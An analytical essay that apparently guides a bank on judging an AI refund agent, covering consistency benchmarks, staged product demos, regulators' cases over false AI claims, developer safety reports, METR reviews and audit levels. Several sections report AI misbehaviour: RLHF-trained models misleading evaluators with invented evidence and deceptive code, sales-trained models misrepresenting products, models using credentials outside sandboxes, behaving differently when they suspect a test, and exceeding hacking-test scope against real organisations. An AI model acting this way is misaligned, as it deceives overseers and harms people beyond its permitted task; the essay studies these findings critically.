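Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do something, but a bank needs to know whether the agent will do it every time. The two can be far apart. If a model's attempts are independent of one another, its chances are:

| Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on 50 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.2% | 24% | almost never |
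| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 92% | 36% |
| 99.8% | almost 100% | 99.2% | 90% |

A developer can report a score of 99% for a model that is wrong 30% of the time by counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it has to make a tenth as many mistakes, getting each step right 99.8% of the time.

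*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built to measure this kind of consistency. A Google team wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

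Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The strict score is still useful because single-try scores of 96% and 98% look nearly the same, although the first model makes twice as many mistakes.

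The strict score also separates models that look nearly equal on the lenient score. The paper compares 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in detail. They all got between 98.5% and 100% on the lenient score, which gives credit for succeeding at least once, but ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% on the strict score. This is good evidence that a test of what a model can do may reveal very little about how dependably it does it. It doesn't prove that dependability is independent of general ability, because the 12 include smaller, faster models, which probably account for many of the low scores.

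The bank can't get an error rate from the exam. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. Humanity's Last Exam used a stricter filter. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers rejected any question that the leading models could answer, which explains why early scores were so low. Scale Labs reported accuracy below 10% and confidence that was far too high. The filter probably exaggerated the overconfidence too, because it removed questions on which the models' confidence was justified.

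Humanity's First Exam also tests single answers, not agents carrying out long tasks. The figure of 36% for 50 steps assumes that mistakes are independent and go uncorrected. If the refund agent instead fails only on one kind of dispute that makes up 2% of cases, it will complete the other 98% however many steps they take.

What the bank can do about the mistakes depends on whether they are random or the agent makes the same ones on every try. If they are random, repetition helps. An agent that is right 98% of the time would be right 99.9% of the time with a majority vote of three independent tries, and it would complete 50 steps about 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake on every try. The top five models solved something in every family at least once, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures,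 and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. A refund agent that reads photographed receipts may therefore make more mistakes than one that reads only transaction records.

Google has tried to protect the exam from the problems of earlier ones. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private and is offering $50,000 in prizes for new everyday questions that the best models get wrong. Other developers might worry that Google holds the private questions for an exam its own models take. However, Rojas reports that the leading model so far, with 92.4%, comes from a competitor.

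The bank can use the same method in its pilot, without the exam, by running each of its 100 disputed charges through the agent four times. If the agent gets the same three charges wrong every time, the bank can look for what they have in common and send similar cases to a clerk. If different charges go wrong on each run, the bank can have the agent decide every case three times and send the case to a clerk whenever the decisions differ. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the clerk would see about 6% of cases.

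## Demonstrations and advertised accuracy

The vendor has also offered the bank a demonstration, in which the agent will investigate five disputed charges. If the agent gets all five right, the bank learns that it can handle those cases under the conditions the vendor arranged, but not how often it fails, what kinds of dispute it can't handle, or how much people helped it.

How far the bank should trust a clean run, with every case correct, depends on how the vendor got it. Suppose a good agent is wrong in 2% of cases and a bad one in 20%. If the bank picks five cases at random, the good agent gets them all right 90% of the time and the bad one 33% of the time, so a clean run multiplies the odds that the agent is good by about 2.8. If the vendor instead sends a video and can film up to ten attempts, even the bad agent has a 98% chance of producing at least one clean run. The video is then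 almost no evidence that the agent is good, even if the footage is genuine.

Selection means showing only the best attempts, such as the best one of ten. Staging means arranging the conditions so that success is more likely than in ordinary use, for example by having a person help. A vendor can do either openly by telling buyers how many attempts it filmed or who helped, but disclosure can't excuse a false claim about the system.

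### Cars and robots with human help

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving along streets and a highway, then parking. Its opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was "not doing anything". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car drove with "no human input at all" (Fortune, 2023).

Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, described how Tesla made the video when he testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Boing Boing (2023) reports that the car was following a predetermined route and that human drivers had intervened to take control. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the video showed abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light. Tech Newsday's *Tesla engineer says self-driving video was staged* (2023) quotes Elluswamy as saying the intent was not to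 "accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016". That might excuse the staging but not the caption. The public learned this more than six years after the video came out, and only because someone had died and the family's lawyers could question Tesla's staff.

Google prompted its Gemini model with still images and text for a December 2023 video, but the video seemed to show the model chatting aloud with someone about what it was seeing. Google acknowledged how it had prompted the model within days. The model's answers were real, but the video did not show that it could follow a live scene.

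Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a company event in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla did not advertise. When an Optimus fell over at a later demonstration, some viewers thought it had moved like a person taking off a virtual reality headset. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether a person was controlling it, but unadvertised remote control at one event gives people a reason to doubt later demonstrations.

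The robot maker 1X is more open about the same practice. Its $20,000 home robot has an "Expert Mode", in which remote workers wearing headsets guide it through chores. DigiconAsia reports that in a demonstration video, the robot needed human control even to pick up a water bottle. Customers who know this can decide whether to buy a robot that a stranger sometimes operates inside their home.

Robot videos mislead even when nobody intends them to. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a laboratory video that showed one second of success and left out months of failed attempts. It also left out the engineers who had guided the robot's movements, arranged the room to suit it or done the work for it. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), the roboticist Jonathan Hurst says people assume more about a humanoid robot that dances than about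 a robot arm making the same moves. Someone who can dance can usually also carry a tray, but a dancing robot may have learned only the dance.

### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple showed a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could answer questions such as when the user's mother's flight would land. It advertised these abilities when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. In March 2025 it postponed their release and withdrew the advertisements.

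Many people assumed that Apple had faked the demonstration. 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation* quotes the commentator John Gruber, who called the demonstration a "concept video" and pointed out that Apple had not shown journalists the features working, even with its own staff at the controls. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" when it began its promotion.

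Apple's executives deny faking anything. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told Stern (2025), in *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*, that the company had filmed "real working software". He said that when Apple's staff began using it themselves, they found it became unreliable once users went "off the beaten path". Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, said the error rate was unacceptable.

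Both sides could be right. A barely working prototype is still working software, and one that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 takes. As 9to5Mac notes, only Apple knows how many takes it needed. If the executives are telling the truth, Apple showed a selected take and made a sincere but mistaken forecast. Its advertising went further, and the advertising industry's own watchdog concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", according to AFP's *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026).

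In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers who said it had not delivered the smarter Siri it promised. Buyers get $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few of them file claims (Gioino, 2026, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*). A judge approved the settlement in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, comments that $25 is little consolation to someone who paid more than $800 for features that never came.

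Apple has since changed how it presents new features. Developers could immediately try almost everything it announced in June 2025, and a year later many of its demonstrations showed a person using a real iPhone, according to AI Directory. The first change came nearly a year before the settlement, so embarrassment may have influenced Apple as much as the money did.

### Error rates in advertisements

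An advertised error rate seems to answer the question that a demonstration leaves open. Like a benchmark score, though, it depends on what the seller chose to count. US officials have challenged several such claims about AI products, along with broader claims about what the products could do:

| Company and product | Claim | What officials alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces, hospital notes (2024) | Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate" | Explain the figures or have an auditor support them; no payment |
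| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | Scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | The claims were false or unsupported | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision, face recognition (2024) | No gender or racial bias | The company lacked evidence | No unsupported claims |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | No unsupported claims; a letter to customers; no payment |
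| Cox Media and two partners, advertising (2026) | AI targets ads using overheard conversations | The service used no voice data | $930,000 |

The attorney general of Texas brought the case against Pieces Technologies, and the FTC brought the others.

Pieces sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for doctors. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The two figures are equal, and a hospital can't learn much from either until it knows which errors count as critical or severe. Suppose 500 of 100,000 notes contain an error and the company grades one of those errors as severe. It could truthfully advertise either an error rate of one in 200 or a severe error rate of one in 100,000.

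The settlement addresses the right problem, because it covers how Pieces defines and supports its metrics. Pieces must disclose the definitions, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can cancel it after one. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its advertised error rate is accurate. The allegation that the rate was "likely inaccurate" isn't a measurement, so the case doesn't establish how often the software made severe errors.

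Workado's claim of 98% accuracy is easier to judge, because independent testing found that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, according to the FTC. The agency alleges that Workado sold the detector for blog posts and other everyday text, although the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. It may have done much better on essays.

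From 2023, Cox Media's sales material told local businesses that its service captured "every casual conversation" near smart devices, as IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening* reports. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone at all. Cox Media must pay $880,000 and its two partners $25,000 each, all to compensate customers, PPC Land (2026) reports. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

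### Whether penalties are large enough

Officials miss some false claims, just as they miss some unsafe systems. If they catch one in ten, a payment like Cox Media's $880,000 has an expected cost of $88,000. A company that expected to earn more than that from a false claim would expect to profit from making it, at least before legal fees and damage to its reputation.

Workado paid nothing under the FTC order, which became final in August 2025, but each later violation can cost it up to $53,088. The financial risk therefore comes almost entirely from repeating a false claim. If 100 advertisements counted as separate violations, the penalties could reach $5.3 million. Workado also had to send customers an FTC-drafted letter, which CyberScoop quotes as stating that, according to the FTC, "we didn't have proof to back up those claims." That letter may hurt a small company that sells accuracy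 more than a modest fine would.

Apple's $250 million settlement may be less than it gained from the advertisements. Assuming, for illustration, a profit of $300 on each extra phone, the settlement equals the profit on about 830,000 phones, well under 1% of the number Apple sells in a year. The advertisements may have sold fewer phones than that, or many more. Apple also faces a lawsuit from shareholders, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, who argue that the delays cost them billions. Apple wants the court to dismiss it, but a loss on that scale would make any listed company reconsider such advertising.

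Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) observes that the standards for adequate evidence of AI performance are also still developing. Even careful vendors therefore can't be sure how much testing is enough, and this uncertainty lets vendors that tested very little argue that they did enough.

Penalties of this size probably deter companies that are already under an order or have a reputation to lose. They do much less to deter a start-up that needs one large contract to survive and may no longer exist to be fined if it fails anyway.

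### Training a model to win approval

The reward for looking reliable can also affect the model itself. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, training can reward those answers too.

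Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are long out of date. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements. They tried two rewards for the reading task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one based on votes in Chatbot Arena.

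| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models became better at inventing evidence and keeping their arguments consistent. On the programming task, where they were rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators thought of.

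In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll cast serious doubt on these results. They inspected the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the stories at all, so training could only teach the model to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were cut short too. Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

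Fluri and colleagues then repeated the version with Arena votes, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to near chance. However, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return, so the original result also depended on the older model or on other details they had changed.

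Together, the two studies are poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but they fit the argument about vendors fairly well. Training improved the presentation when whoever gave the reward couldn't tell which answers were correct, and improved the answers when they could.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronic goods, reinforcing the pitches that simulated customers chose. After one kind of training, people preferred one model's new pitches to its old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although it was instructed to be truthful. The other model's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after a different kind of training that hardly improved its sales. The increases are small and don't track the sales gains closely, so this is modest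 evidence that pressure to sell makes models less honest.

### What a pilot adds

Apple had already filmed the new Siri working when its staff used it and found it unreliable. A bank considering an AI system for disputed charges can check for the same problem before buying by piloting the system on its own cases.

The bank should compare the agent's decisions with outcomes it already knows, rather than ask clerks whether the agent's explanations look right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with hints from an AI. When participants got feedback on the results, their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful ones stayed about the same. There was no such fall without feedback. A department could use the refund agent for six months and come to like it without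 learning its error rate.

The bank's records contain mistakes too. If its clerks decided 3% of past disputes wrongly, an agent that is always right will seem wrong on 3% of them. Someone therefore has to review every case where the agent and the records disagree, preferably without knowing which decision was the agent's.

Some advertised figures are easy to check this way. A Workado customer could have run the detector on 20 texts whose authors they knew. A detector that is right 98% of the time will almost certainly get at least 17 right, while one that is right 53% of the time has about a 0.3% chance of doing so. Pieces' rate is much harder to confirm. A hospital would need about 300,000 notes in a row without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes a note, checking them would take 25,000 hours.

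Disproving such a claim can take much less work than confirming it. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 notes would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. If the advertised rate were correct, the chance would be 3%. One severe error in 3,000 notes would be a good reason to ask the company how it got its figure. Official penalties matter most for claims like this, which buyers can sometimes disprove but can hardly ever confirm.

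A random sample may also miss the cases that cause the most trouble. If 2% of the bank's disputes involve foreign currency, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them. The bank can add 50 such cases and then weight the results by each type's share of all disputes. An agent that is wrong in 30% of foreign-currency disputes and 4% of the rest has an overall error rate of about 4.5%, which looks acceptable despite the high error rate in foreign-currency disputes.

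The vendor may want its engineers present during the pilot. They can fix a faulty connection to the bank's records, but if they also correct the agent's decisions, the bank is testing the engineers as well. The bank should ask for a log of every change and every case a person worked on. If the agent needed a person for one case in ten, the bank can still buy it, but it should find out who will do that work after the contract is signed and who will pay for it.

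## Safety evaluations reported by AI developers

A pilot can show how often the refund agent makes mistakes on the bank's own cases. It probably won't show whether the underlying model would use a password it came across to open records it shouldn't see, because that might happen only once in thousands of tasks. For risks like this, the bank depends largely on the model's developer, which tests the model before release and publishes some of the results.

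### What system cards and risk reports contain

A system card covers one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, how good it is at hacking, how much research it can do, and how often it refuses harmful requests. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A fraudster could hide instructions in an uploaded receipt, so the section on prompt injection may be the most useful part for the bank.

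A developer uses a risk report to argue for a conclusion about several models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

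The developer writes both documents and chooses most of the tests, but some of the results are unflattering. The Opus 5.5 card reports that in one set of agent tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false. A bank would want to know that before letting the model explain refund decisions to customers.

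Outsiders can check some parts of what AI developers report about safety. Anyone can test whether a released model refuses harmful requests or falls for prompt injection. Only invited testers can try unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and no outsider can check claims about training, internal monitoring or staff surveys unless the developer opens its records. When Anthropic published a survey of how much AI had raised its employees' productivity, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had to ask how the survey question was worded and how long people had spent answering it.

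The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both got a D+ for existential safety. The index assesses policies, governance and disclosure, so a developer could raise its grade by publishing a better plan without changing any model. The grades are a reasonable guide to how seriously a company prepares for risks, but they don't show whether an agent will misuse a password.

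### Tests that a model may recognise

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, much less often than Mythos 5 did. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

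Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. It makes a good result weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, just as advance notice weakened the pollution audits in Gujarat. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may have made the model careful in situations that resemble tests but less careful elsewhere.

Either Mythos 5.2 has learned to stay within its limits, or it has learned to do so only when a situation looks like a test. The second explanation could account for the whole drop in the out-of-bounds rate, from 39% to 3.1%, only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it never goes out of bounds when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so as often as Mythos 5 did.

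Published figures for how often the model suspects a test fall on both sides of 92%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators in Anthropic's automated audits looked inside the model and found signs in 43% of transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If that share also applied in the sandbox, the out-of-bounds rate in the other 57% of scenarios could be at most 5.4%, and most of the improvement would be real. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model suspected a test that often in the sandbox, it could go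 out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect one.

Neither figure comes from the sandbox test. The 43% is probably the better guide, because a passing thought that a scenario might be a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Opus 5.5 also did about as well in the sandbox with less awareness. This slightly favours real improvement, but cheema complains that the system card contains little or nothing about how, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

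A model that recognises a safety test could look either better or worse than it is. It could look worse because it may act less carefully when it believes nothing is real than it would in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

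Better evidence could come from ordinary use. If out-of-bounds actions also fell by about nine-tenths in ordinary use between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the improvement would be hard to dismiss as specific to tests. Researchers could also rerun real customers' tasks in a sandbox, which would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. With access to the model's internals, they could try suppressing its awareness of being tested. If it then went out of bounds more often, that would suggest that part of the good test result depended on this awareness.

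A different test can also contradict a reassuring one. In June, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Still, a reader of the June assessment would hardly have expected this result.

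### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times, with very different access:

| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Company test scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
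| Misalignment section of the risk report, October | The internal risk report only | Could redact it or veto publication, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research, November | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact it, and removed most of the key evidence |

The September review relied heavily on information Anthropic gave METR, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was "relatively lightweight" by its own description. A buyer who reads only that METR reviewed a model can't tell how thorough the review was or how much it relied on the developer's information.

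METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to make each new model safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between August 12 and October 29. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

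In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

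METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The two sides' estimates differ less than this suggests. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, which means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The Opus 5.5 card's statement in September that Anthropic's measures didn't show a sustained doubling attributable to AI could therefore be correct, but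 a reader who took it to mean that a doubling was far off would have been badly misled.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, since the data covered training methods and computing power. The redactions could also spare the company embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason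 mattered. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for it but wishes it had redacted less. METR called the access "unprecedented", and giving a critic eleven weeks with its data suggests that Anthropic wanted more than a favourable quotation. Even without a fee, METR has some reason to be gentle because it needs Anthropic's permission to come back, so its criticism is stronger evidence than its agreement.

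Preparing for outside review also turned up a break-in that Anthropic had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search was incomplete rather than dishonest, but Anthropic might not have noticed the gap if it hadn't been preparing for outside review.

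METR had earlier found that the February risk report's section on AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). For example, METR thought a survey of how employees used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk. Ordinary readers could have spotted some of these weaknesses, but they could not have discovered that the private August report was less certain than the public one.

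### What employees say about unreleased models

Developers' employees may know about problems that no published document covers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

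OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of employees agree. But some researchers have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that executives and senior researchers understate their private fears in public, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Neither had an obvious commercial reason to say so. Coxon also said he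 didn't think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, eWeek reports.

These fears are mostly about models the bank can't buy, and they don't help much in estimating how often a released model gets refunds wrong. They matter more if the vendor plans to move its agent to each new model as it comes out. The bank could agree in advance to use the next model based on an older model's record, even though the developer's own staff have doubts about the next one.

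### Whether holding a model back is a costly signal

A developer that refuses to sell its best model gives up revenue. By Spence's reasoning, the refusal is good evidence of a serious commitment to safety only if it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one.

In a simple example, two developers could each earn 100 by releasing a new model. The careful one subtracts 80 for expected harm and the careless one subtracts only 10, so release is worth 20 to the first and 90 to the second. If holding the model back earns a reputation for caution worth 50 in later sales, only the careful developer will do so, and buyers can learn something from its decision.

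But a developer that holds back can use the computers that would have served customers for research instead. If that research is worth 60 to either company, the careful developer comes out 40 ahead by holding back, even before counting its reputation. The careless developer loses 30 but gains 50 in reputation. Both therefore hold back, so buyers can't use that choice to tell which developer is careful.

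The second case may be closer to the truth. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that employees used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so keeping it internal wasn't much of a sacrifice either. A company can also withhold a model because it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

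Developers also give up little by briefly delaying a release. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 it said it would soon release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Investors can take an announcement that a model is too dangerous to release as evidence that it is capable.

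Anthropic's decision in April not to release Claude Mythos to the public looks more substantial. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser. He compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, an earlier language model that turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos was much more specific, and outsiders could later check it against the flaws the model had found.

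The delay in training that Anthropic mentioned to Mills could be an even stronger signal, because a company can't use a model internally before training it. But Anthropic's statement doesn't include the length of the delay, and six months would be a much stronger signal than a week. Even a long delay would be evidence about the developer's caution, not about the quality of the products it sells.

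### Levels of assurance in outside audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose grading audits of leading AI developers by how much they can establish. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and time | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of the model, some internal documents and interviews; weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
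| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, testing logs, decision records and staff across departments; months | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision; several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

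At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, checks whether the company published only its favourable results, confirms that customers are getting the model it examined, and looks for behaviour that could distort test results. An outsider would need roughly AAL-2 access to find out why Mythos 5.2 did so well in the sandbox.

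Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. In its November assessment, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 requires but examined only one question. A full audit would also cover misuse, information security and the model's reliability.

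Developers mainly object that an auditor could leak their training methods or carry ideas from one client to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest measures that companies already use during mergers, such as having a few people read sensitive files on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count this against it. Such a rule could have helped FedRAMP's reviewers when Microsoft didn't supply its diagrams.

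These measures protect the developer's secrets, but a buyer still sees only the summary. The bank then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and it needs a reason to do so.

The cost of audits is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Even several million dollars a year is trivial for Anthropic, but a rule that applied to every developer could shut out small ones, as the price of Common Criteria approval has done. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying for audits. Many experts in advanced AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding all of them might leave too few. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares directly and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

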